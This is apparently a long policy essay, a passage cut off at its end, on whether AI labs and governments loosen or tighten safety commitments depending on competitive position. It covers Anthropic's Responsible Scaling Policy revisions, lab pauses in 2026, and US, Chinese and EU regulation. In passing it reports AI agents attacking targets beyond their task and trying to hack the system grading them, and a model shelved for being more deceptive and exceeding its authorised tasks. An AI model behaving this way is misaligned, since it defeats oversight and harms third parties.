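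### Anthropic promises a pause from behind and drops it at the front

Anthropic made its strictest promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, when its best model, Claude 2, was weaker than GPT-4 on most tests. If labs loosen safety commitments when they fall behind, as is commonly claimed, we would expect a trailing lab to avoid such a promise. But the promise was easy to make at the time, because Anthropic's models were far from any of the danger thresholds.

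The company loosened other parts of the policy as its models improved. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records several examples. The first version of the policy required stronger safeguards if a model became able to copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic changed this to require only more tests and faster preparation. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to design the tests for each danger level before its models reached the level below.

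On 14 May 2025, Anthropic dropped the requirement that its next set of security measures stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that few employees could steal one and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of ordinary users. Eight days after the change, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model covered by those measures. The timing suggests that Anthropic examined its promises more critically when it would soon have to keep them.

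The promise to pause survived all of these revisions. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still had a section called "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling". Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no such section. By then Anthropic was competing for first place, within a few points of Google DeepMind and OpenAI on Epoch AI's index.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

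Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Anthropic had acknowledged in the policy itself that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", though Kaplan's comment makes the company sound as if it is losing.

Both statements can be true, because Kaplan was describing what would happen if Anthropic kept its promise. The company expected that following its own policy would put it behind, which is different from believing it was already behind. A leading lab can expect this as easily as a trailing one, and it has more to lose from a pause because it could lose its lead.

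Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has given the most detailed defence of it. He says Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next danger thresholds within about two years. People at the company generally thought the old policy would then require it to protect its models against theft by states. Karnofsky saw no way to do that in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much.

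He thinks the promise was also distorting the company's risk assessments. If Anthropic concluded that a model had crossed a threshold, it would face requirements it could not meet, so its staff had a reason to conclude that the model had not crossed it. He argues that dropping the promise made it easier to be honest about the danger. This is a good argument, but any rule with serious consequences gives people a reason to misreport, and people don't usually abolish rules because of that. Outside evaluators could also have reduced this incentive.

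Karnofsky also believes that some companies not far behind the front would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, and that the pause would help them raise money and recruit staff. He expected that, in the political climate of early 2026, a pause would make Anthropic look deluded rather than alarm anyone into action. He did not rule out a unilateral pause under other circumstances. He also argued that the leader of a race can most credibly offer a draw, which gives a careful lab a reason to want the lead.

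Williams and Freund, two researchers at GovAI, at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, but later came to view it more favorably. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes three options the company had: keep the promise and actually pause, keep it and use its exception for careless rivals, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third because the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

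They still see a loss, because a pause would have been a convincing signal that the danger was serious, and a report that calls the risk unacceptable while justifying a release will not get the same reaction. They also point out that Anthropic used to plan for strong safeguards that it could lower, and now plans for weaker ones that it may strengthen. The old policy envisaged strong protection against theft by states, which is now only a recommendation for the whole industry.

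Many people had taken the promise as binding. Some critics said that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them it was, and that people had chosen jobs because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom, and that he had always expected the policy to change dramatically. Williams and Freund partly agree with the critics, because Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and did not correct it. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic now commits to safety only when it is in the lead, "unless they change their minds again".

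### What Anthropic added

Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with a promise to publish more. Its new risk reports cover every model it has released, along with internal models that pose significantly more risk than the public ones. Including internal models is useful because a lab can do dangerous things with a model it never releases. In each report, Anthropic must assess the overall danger and explain why it is going ahead. Williams and Freund say no other frontier lab does this in a structured way.

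Anthropic's commitment to outside review applies only when it has a "highly capable" model and has removed significant parts of the published report. The reviewer must publish written findings, and Anthropic can restrict what the reviewer discloses only to protect confidential information. Karnofsky says that the company set a high threshold because outside review was experimental, and that it had already begun a trial review of its first report.

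Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as targets it will grade itself on, not hard commitments. Anthropic says it had met two of these goals by 2 April 2026. It had launched a set of ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on how keeping data for longer or shorter periods could improve its safeguards. Both goals were achievable, as Karnofsky intended, but neither could stop a model from being developed or released.

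Version 3.0 also left out any reference to hacking, which the old policy had listed as an ability Anthropic was still assessing. Within six months, hacking by AI models was the industry's most pressing safety problem.

### The summer of 2026

The government imposed some of the restraint that followed. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with American export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials decided it had similar capabilities. The suspension and the delay are therefore little evidence of how the labs behave when they are ahead.

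Anthropic had already chosen to limit access to Mythos Preview in April, and it still sells its strongest model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against hacking and biological misuse, but organisations must apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model. Anthropic loses some customers this way, though only a lab with an unusually dangerous model needs such an arrangement.

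In early June, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that governments should make the rules and that companies should not do so alone, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Their positions moved closer together in July, when more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. Amodei, Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours.

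Both companies then paused some of their training. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. However, the incidents that prompted the letter could have led to the pauses without it. Kaplan's signature was consistent with what he had said in February, because the letter called for all the leading labs to slow down and he had objected only to Anthropic doing so alone.

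At the end of September, OpenAI went further and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It did so because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

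This is a stronger example of restraint than OpenAI's two-week training pause because the company gave up a finished product. It was also behind Anthropic in revenue by then, which gave it a strong commercial reason to launch. However, a model that disobeys its users might have sold badly, so the company may have had commercial as well as safety reasons to hold it back.

### Amodei asks everyone to slow down

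*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Amodei argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because labs were using it to build the next generation of AI. He worried that this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results.

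Amodei's other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. A large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought every lab should behave as if the incident had happened to it.

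Amodei had not supported earlier calls for a pause. He wrote that the models of 2023 were too simple for anyone to learn much from them about controlling more powerful ones, but that researchers could now use an extra year or two well. Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee regardless of what others did. His other two proposals required coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments. He argued that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice commercial advantage or America's lead.

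On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. Amodei presented the delay and several other measures as first steps towards laws he wanted for the whole industry.

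Anthropic held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Its CEO also said that the company had limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

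Anthropic was also transferring more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to alignment, security and monitoring, having already moved dozens of other technical staff there, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The transfers may matter more than the delay, since they take skilled labor away from making the models more capable and have no end date.

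Amodei said that no safety incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the training delay. He may have meant only that nothing had gone wrong with that particular model. His September essay strongly suggests that the summer's incidents contributed to the delay.

### How much did the delay slow Anthropic down?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", given how small he thinks the gaps between labs are. Six weeks would use up almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and about an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over China.

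*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a very different figure. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks that is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep improving existing models and preparing better methods for the next one, which makes up for most of the lost time.

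Waiting before using new models for research has a larger effect, because it slows the process by which AI speeds up its own development. The AI Futures Project assumed that a lab would keep to the waiting period for as long as AI progress is accelerating:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
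| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians from very wide ranges of possible outcomes. Anthropic has committed to the 14-day wait only as an experiment. Lifland welcomes the wait but wants much more, including a pause in AI research while the US tries to negotiate an international slowdown.

Even if the training delay barely slowed AI progress, six more weeks of security work would be valuable if thieves could copy the new model in November but not in January. But if Lifland's small estimate is right, Anthropic risked only a few days of its lead, which makes the delay weaker evidence of what a leader will sacrifice.

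It is also unclear whether Anthropic would have started pretraining in November without the pause. One commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and was moving its computing power to later stages, as labs regularly do. Another replied that employees would probably expose such a deception. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic could in principle settle the question.

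Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), so investors did not treat the delay as a major sacrifice. They might have liked the caution, thought six weeks unimportant, or been responding to something else. Nolan reported that rumors had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption.

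### Did a lead make restraint affordable, or did alarm make it necessary?

Anthropic's position in November 2026 may help explain its decision, if a comfortable lead encourages caution. It had the top score on Raschka's index and had overtaken OpenAI in revenue. It had just raised $81 billion by listing its shares, so a slower product schedule was unlikely to leave it short of money. Amodei also believed that America's lead over China left room for caution.

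A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the Chinese threat had recently become less pressing, because Chinese companies were starting to fall behind after American labs made it harder to train on their models' answers. The public scores don't clearly support this, since Raschka's measure of the lag was lower in early November than in July. The gap between the two sides' unreleased models may have grown, but only insiders would know whether it has.

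Alarm is a more likely explanation for Anthropic's measures than spare time. The measures match the dangers that Amodei described. Anthropic strengthened its security against theft, its filters against misuse and its monitoring of its own models, and it slightly restricted the use of AI to improve AI. A lab that simply had time to spare could have spent it on many other things. A few weeks earlier, METR had also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and attributed much of the increase to AI itself.

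OpenAI's behavior suggests the same conclusion. It shelved a model two months before Anthropic announced its delay, even though it was behind Anthropic in revenue. The table lists these decisions with the earlier ones.

| Date | Lab | Its position | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Behind | Promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Narrowly ahead | Squeezed its safety tests into a week |
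| April 2025 | OpenAI | Ahead, with a shrinking lead | Cut testing times and loosened its framework |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | About level | Dropped its promise to pause |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Behind in revenue | Shelved a finished model |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Narrowly ahead | Delayed training and held back general releases |

Whether a lab was ahead or behind is a poor guide to whether it loosened or tightened its practices. Labs that were narrowly ahead loosened them twice and tightened them once, while both decisions by a lab that was behind favored caution. The date of a decision is a better guide, since both labs moved towards fewer restrictions from 2024 until February 2026 and towards more after the incidents of summer 2026.

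Alarm can't be the whole explanation either, because it didn't affect every lab in the same way. Meta saw the same incidents but began publishing its models' weights again in August, partly to compete with Chinese labs. Politics may also have mattered. By late November, voters had turned against AI companies in the midterm elections, and Democratic leaders had promised to regulate the industry. Anthropic faced pressure from its old allies too. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day it listed its shares, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared it was not a safe lab.

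Most likely, alarm determined when the labs slowed down, and competition limited how much they slowed. Anthropic accepted a six-week delay that may have shortened its lead by only days. It did not stop, and Amodei still called a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Amodei also thinks that being in front has a downside for safety. In the November essay he defended what he calls the race to the top, in which a lab adopts a careful practice and rivals copy it to compete for staff and customers. He argued that a leading lab can do more to improve its rivals' practices, but conceded that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He added that a lab that isn't leading can still set an example, though a weaker one.

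Mowshowitz draws a harsher conclusion from this concession. He argues that if a lab can set an example from second place, racing for first speeds up its rivals more than it makes them careful, particularly if its example is inadequate. His objection depends on how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals. Nobody has measured that, but the labs were already racing before Anthropic reached the front.

Anthropic's next decision may be more informative than the delay itself. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. If a rival is clearly ahead by then and Anthropic still waits, that would be good evidence that its caution doesn't depend on being in the lead.

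## The United States and China: regulation by the two leading countries

The two countries are easier to rank than the leading American labs, since American models stayed ahead of Chinese ones on most measures from 2023 to 2026, usually by several months. The US repealed its main federal safety rules in 2025 and returned to the subject only cautiously in 2026, while China softened one important set of rules in 2023 and then kept adding others. This is closer to the reverse of what we would expect if governments loosened safety commitments when they believed they were behind and tightened them when they felt ahead.

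### Washington's first rules and their repeal

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179* describes it as a broad set of safety, security and civil-rights requirements. The order required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations (the same threshold California later used) to tell the government about the training, their protection of the model weights and the results of their safety tests. This gave officials information about the labs that they had not had before, but the order didn't stop anyone from releasing a model.

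On the day of the signing, the White House said that America "already leads in AI innovation". The United States had therefore tightened its rules while it thought it was ahead, as we would expect if the claim were true.

The United States removed these rules fifteen months later, while it still thought it was ahead. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office (CounselStack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). Three days later he signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of America's "global AI dominance". If an agency couldn't withdraw a rule at once, it had to grant every exemption the rule allowed in the meantime. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich democracies, calls this a "fundamental reorientation" away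 from managing risk and towards competition.

Trump's order describes the US as having "long been at the forefront" of AI and gives its purpose as keeping that position. It does not suggest that the US was behind.

The change of governing party explains the repeal of Biden's order much better than any new belief about China. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform. DeepSeek's R1 came out on the day of the repeal but can't explain it, because R1 became a political issue only a week later, when markets panicked and Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry.

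### A plan for a leader that could lose

In July 2025 the White House set out the administration's own policy in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan calls America "the global leader" in data center construction, computing hardware performance and models, but its introduction describes the opportunity as "ours to seize, or to lose".

Much of the plan is about removing rules. It recommends that officials:

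- look for federal regulations that hinder AI and repeal or revise them
- review the Federal Trade Commission's investigations from the Biden years, in case they burden AI companies
- consider a state's AI laws when deciding how much AI-related federal money it gets

The plan also contains some safety measures. The government's testing center, CAISI, would work with the labs to evaluate whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks and weapons. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and the plan calls for enforcing this rule instead of relying on institutions to report that they comply. This was stricter than the earlier policy, though it applies more to biology laboratories than to AI companies.

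The plan cites America's lead as one reason for testing, on the grounds that American models are the most capable and their dangers therefore preview what adversaries will soon have. The administration thus used its lead to argue for more caution about weapons and, a few pages earlier, used the need to keep that lead to argue for fewer rules on companies. Someone who knew only that officials felt ahead could not have predicted whether they would argue for more caution or fewer rules.

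### The move against state laws

With few federal rules left to remove, the administration and its allies in Congress turned to state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

Trump tried again by executive order that December. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told other officials to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws they judged onerous. A few days earlier he had written online, "We are beating ALL COUNTRIES at this point in the race", but added that this would not last if fifty states were involved in making the rules.

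An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this was more an attempt to loosen regulation than a success. California's SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks later. According to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation, the White House asked Congress in 2026 to override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, but the proposal had not become law by July.

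California's legislature found that the state was "leading the world" in AI and imposed new duties on developers. Within three months, the President said that the country was beating the world and tried to remove such duties. The two were talking about largely the same companies, and they differed far more in their politics than in their views of who was winning.

### Partial tightening in 2026

The administration became more interested in safety in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model exposed serious flaws in widely used software. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a larger role in AI policy because financial institutions had warned him about advanced models. One fear was that attackers could disrupt the Federal Reserve systems that banks use to pay one another.

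In June, Trump ordered officials to create a process for reviewing frontier models before release. They presented it to the leading companies in August but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports the main terms, citing people familiar with the process. A developer may give the government a model for up to 30 days before launch. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the process covers, using tests that may be classified. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment, and even the company's staff may have limited access to it.

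That last term could be a real burden for a lab that uses its newest model for research. But the arrangement is voluntary and appears to exclude open-weight models. Nolan noted a view that excluding them could help companies that are trying to catch up. Excluding them would also leave out the Chinese models that worry Washington most.

Critics disagreed about whether the process was too strong or too weak. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors light regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, objected that a rulebook known only to the companies can't protect the public.

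The US government also used existing powers against particular models that summer, when export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Together, these measures were stricter than federal policy a year earlier. However, companies could refuse the August process, unlike Biden's reporting requirement.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term he now prefers for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits that developers of frontier models should have:

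1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They should also keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of the above and makes sure problems get fixed.

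The accord's structure resembles the way banks manage financial risk, and some companies promised more in it than they had before. But TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of consequences for companies that ignore it, and noted that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves.

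The accord also leaves companies free to develop AI as fast as they like. In Gan's model of competing labs, the accord does not slow the race, because each lab still gains just as much from finishing first. Audits could lower the risk by getting labs to put more effort into safety, but in that model extra safety effort achieves much less than a shared limit on how fast all labs can develop AI.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the industry was accepting responsibility. The text allows the measures to be made law eventually. A few days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Bessent and Vice President JD Vance among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump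 announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

The accord tightens the companies' published commitments, since it includes promises that some of them had not made before, but it hardly changes what the government requires of them.

### "We can't pause"

Three weeks before the accord, leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for some way to slow down. Bessent answered for the administration on 8 September, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters".

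Bessent had been making similar points all year. In May he called it "of utmost importance" that the US keep its lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He plainly thought the US was ahead.

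Bessent argues that China will not stop, so an American pause would let it take the lead, and that losing the lead would be a disaster.

Even if China would not stop, a pause would not necessarily end the American lead. A country that is seven months ahead and pauses for one month is still six months ahead if its rival continues at the same speed. The lead might shrink by even less, because Chinese labs learn partly by copying American ones. The argument that pausing would give China the lead therefore works against a pause longer than the lead, but it is much weaker against an extra month of testing and doesn't apply to safety rules that cause no delay.

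In the basic race model, greater enmity makes a leader less careful even if its lead stays the same. The third step, that nothing else matters if China wins, puts enmity at or near its maximum. Bessent may therefore be refusing to pause more because of how bad he thinks a Chinese victory would be than because of how close he thinks China is to winning.

A trailing country could use the same argument, since a pause would leave it even further behind. The argument therefore applies to any country considering a pause alone, unless that country has a large lead.

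### Ahead but threatened

American officials have mostly said that the United States is ahead but could soon lose its lead. If that counts as a third state, distinct from being ahead and being behind, then Washington's loosening in 2025 is no longer a counterexample to the claim, because the government acted out of fear of falling behind.

In the one-shot race model, a leader with a small lead takes far fewer precautions than one with a large lead, which gives some reason to treat secure and threatened leaders differently. However, weightlifters who had a close rival below them and none above chose lighter weights, so a threat from behind made them more careful.

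The larger problem is that including actors who are "ahead but threatened" can make the claim impossible to refute. If loosening by a trailing actor confirms it, and so does loosening by a leader that fears being overtaken, then only loosening by a leader that felt secure in its lead could count against it. Politicians almost never say they feel secure, because warning of a threat helps them raise money and pass or defeat bills.

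The American record shows how little work the description does:

| Date | What Washington did | Direction | How officials described the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Required reports from developers of the largest models | Tightened | Already leading |
| January 2025 | Revoked that order | Loosened | At the forefront, and must stay there |
| July 2025 | Published the Action Plan | Mostly loosened | The global leader, in a race it must win |
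| December 2025 | Moved against state AI laws | Tried to loosen | Beating everyone, but not for long under fifty sets of rules |
| June to August 2026 | Created a voluntary review before release | Tightened slightly | Ahead, with China's rise the biggest risk |
| September 2026 | Signed the accord with six companies | Tightened slightly, without enforcement | Ahead, and unable to pause |

Officials consistently called the US a leader, and from 2025 onwards they usually added that it could lose that position. Their description stayed the same in 2025 and 2026, so it can't explain why policy moved in opposite directions in those two years.

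The idea can be tested if it means that a threatened leader loosens more as its lead shrinks, because the size of the lead can be estimated without relying on what politicians say. On that reading, Washington should have loosened in the summer of 2026, when Kimi K3 had just come within about three months of the American frontier, after years in which the average gap was about seven months. The administration instead created its review process and then signed the accord. That counts against both the "threatened" version of the claim and the close-race explanation.

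Fear of losing the lead may still have kept those measures weak. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On this reading, Washington moved towards tighter rules because it was alarmed about cyberattacks, but the race with China limited how far it went, much as competition seems to have limited Anthropic's pause. But Trump has opposed regulation in many industries where China isn't a serious rival, so he might have preferred a voluntary accord anyway.

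### China softens a draft

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023. ChatGPT was less than five months old, and Chinese companies were hurrying to produce something comparable. Baidu had shown its chatbot in March and disappointed investors. The draft was strict, even though few people in the Chinese industry could have thought they were ahead.

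The final version appeared in July, and it was much easier to comply with.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anyone developing or using generative AI to serve the public in China | Exempts organisations that don't offer a service to the public in mainland China |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve its quality |
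| Accuracy of output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve it |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months so that it doesn't recur | Act promptly, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
| Security assessment | Before any public service | Only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Penalties | Its own fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) | Relies mostly on existing laws |

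Both versions require AI to uphold "core socialist values". The government mainly relaxed terms that would have slowed developers down or required the impossible, such as guaranteeing that billions of pages of training text were true. The exemption for work that doesn't reach the public also left labs free to train and test models before launching them.

This is the best Chinese example in support of the claim. On 28 April, between the two versions, the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to developing artificial general intelligence and to preventing its risks. The Cyberspace Administration had issued the draft alone, but six other bodies, including the economic planning commission and the science ministry, joined it in issuing the final text. Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, have argued that Chinese AI policy generally depends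 on the leadership's confidence in the country's technology and on the state of the economy, and that the Party gives companies more room when both look weak.

The second of these alone could explain the change in 2023. China's recovery from the pandemic was faltering, more than a fifth of its young urban workers were unemployed, and the government was winding down a long campaign against the country's internet companies. It had good reason to regulate a promising new industry lightly, regardless of which country was leading in AI.

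Governments often soften a draft after companies complain about it, so a milder final text is weak evidence that the government was worried about rivals. China's final text was milder than the draft but still tightened the law, because China previously had no rules specifically for generative AI.

### New Chinese rules as the gap narrowed

If China tightens as it catches up, the years after DeepSeek's breakthrough should show it. Some of the record does.

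In March 2025 the Chinese government issued rules, effective that September, requiring labels on AI-generated content. Services must add a visible or audible label where people might be misled, as well as a hidden one in the file's data. Social media platforms must check for the hidden labels and mark content that seems to be AI-generated. In October 2025 legislators amended the Cybersecurity Law to mention AI for the first time. The amendment supports research and computing power, and calls for better ethics rules, risk monitoring and supervision. That December the Cyberspace Administration proposed rules for chatbots that act like human companions. Under the draft, a service would have to remind users to take a break after two hours and bring in a human if someone threatened suicide.

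China's growing confidence probably didn't cause it to introduce these rules, although the dates fit. The regulator published its draft of the labelling rules in September 2024, four months before R1, so DeepSeek's success can't have prompted them. The companion rules address harm to users that would be just as worrying if China were far behind.

In April 2025, three months after R1's release, China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the Politburo that China still had weaknesses in basic theory and key technologies and should acknowledge the gap. In the same speech he asked for faster work on AI laws and for systems to warn of risks and respond to emergencies. He was calling for more safety rules while admitting that China was behind, which is the opposite of what we would expect if governments loosen safety commitments when they believe they are falling behind.

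The fate of a general AI law also fits badly with the idea that rising confidence led China to tighten regulation. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. Its 2025 plan, published in the months after R1, replaced the draft law with a vaguer reference to legislation on AI's healthy development. Shelving China's most ambitious proposal didn't loosen an existing rule, since no such law had ever been in force, but it shows that catching up did not produce a general push for regulation.

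Most of the rules that China added do little to slow its labs. A company can label its videos and interrupt its users without delaying the training of its next model. In 2023, the government weakened the provisions that would have slowed developers. Beijing may therefore be tightening rules where doing so barely slows its labs, as Washington did in 2026. If so, competition influences the kind of rules a country adopts more than the number of them.

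### Export controls that guard and restrain

The export controls that China proposed in October 2026, shortly before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, would cover AI tools for writing malware and finding vulnerabilities. They could prevent misuse by foreign criminals, but China has also used export controls to guard valuable technology. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added technology for recommending content to its list of restricted exports. Companies need a licence to export anything on that list, so any sale that included TikTok's algorithm would need the Chinese government's approval.

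The 2026 draft would tighten regulation by limiting what developers can send abroad. It also suggests that the Chinese government has some confidence in the country's technology, because a country that is far behind has little that others would want to take. But the government already thought in 2020 that China had technology worth protecting, so the draft may not reflect any recent gain on the US.

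The draft is also poor evidence about safety, since a country could restrict exports of hacking tools purely to keep them from its rivals. China's treatment of open-weight models doesn't settle whether safety or competition matters more. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have all released such models, some of them close to the American frontier, as Nolan points out. Keeping dangerous tools from criminals and keeping valuable technology from rivals would both be strong reasons to restrict models that anyone can download. Beijing has let the releases continue, perhaps because it values having the rest of the world build on Chinese models.

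### Talking while racing

The two governments also began to cooperate in 2026, after one earlier attempt. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024, but the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In November 2024, however, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

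Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the countries "two leading AI powers", a more confident description than Xi had given the year before. In September the presidents agreed on a system to alert each other to dangerous AI incidents. By November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, the plan included a direct channel for such warnings, as well as exchanges on how to test advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the plan contained no commitment to slow down.

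A hotline is easy for rivals to accept because it slows neither of them down. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends keeping the talks similarly modest. Technical experts would exchange methods for dealing with cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable systems, and the talks would exclude export controls and open-source policy.

Two American officials have drawn opposite conclusions about how being behind affects China's willingness to talk. Bessent said in May that China was interested in guardrails because the US was ahead, and that there would be no discussions if China were leading. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks China naturally sees American proposals for limits as "a trap". A country that is behind can want limits because they restrain the leader, or reject them because they would keep it in second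 place.

The timing slightly favors Sullivan's view. China agreed to regular talks when its models were closer to America's than they had been in 2024. But both governments had also just seen what Mythos could do to their banks and networks, which would have been a reason to talk regardless of the gap between their models.

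## Europe, Britain, Japan and South Korea: regulation by countries that see themselves as behind

The United States and China can each hope to build the world's most capable AI. The European Union, Britain, Japan and South Korea have little chance of doing so, and many of their officials and advisers say they are behind. These four have made very different choices about safety. If governments loosen safety commitments when they believe they are falling behind, all four should have loosened theirs. The models of longer races mostly predict that a distant follower will stop racing, which would leave it with little reason to cut safety.

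### The EU adopts its law from behind

The European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act bans a few practices and regulates "high-risk" systems. These include AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, and AI that keeps products such as medical devices safe. A company that sells such a system must manage its risks, document how it works and make sure people can oversee it.

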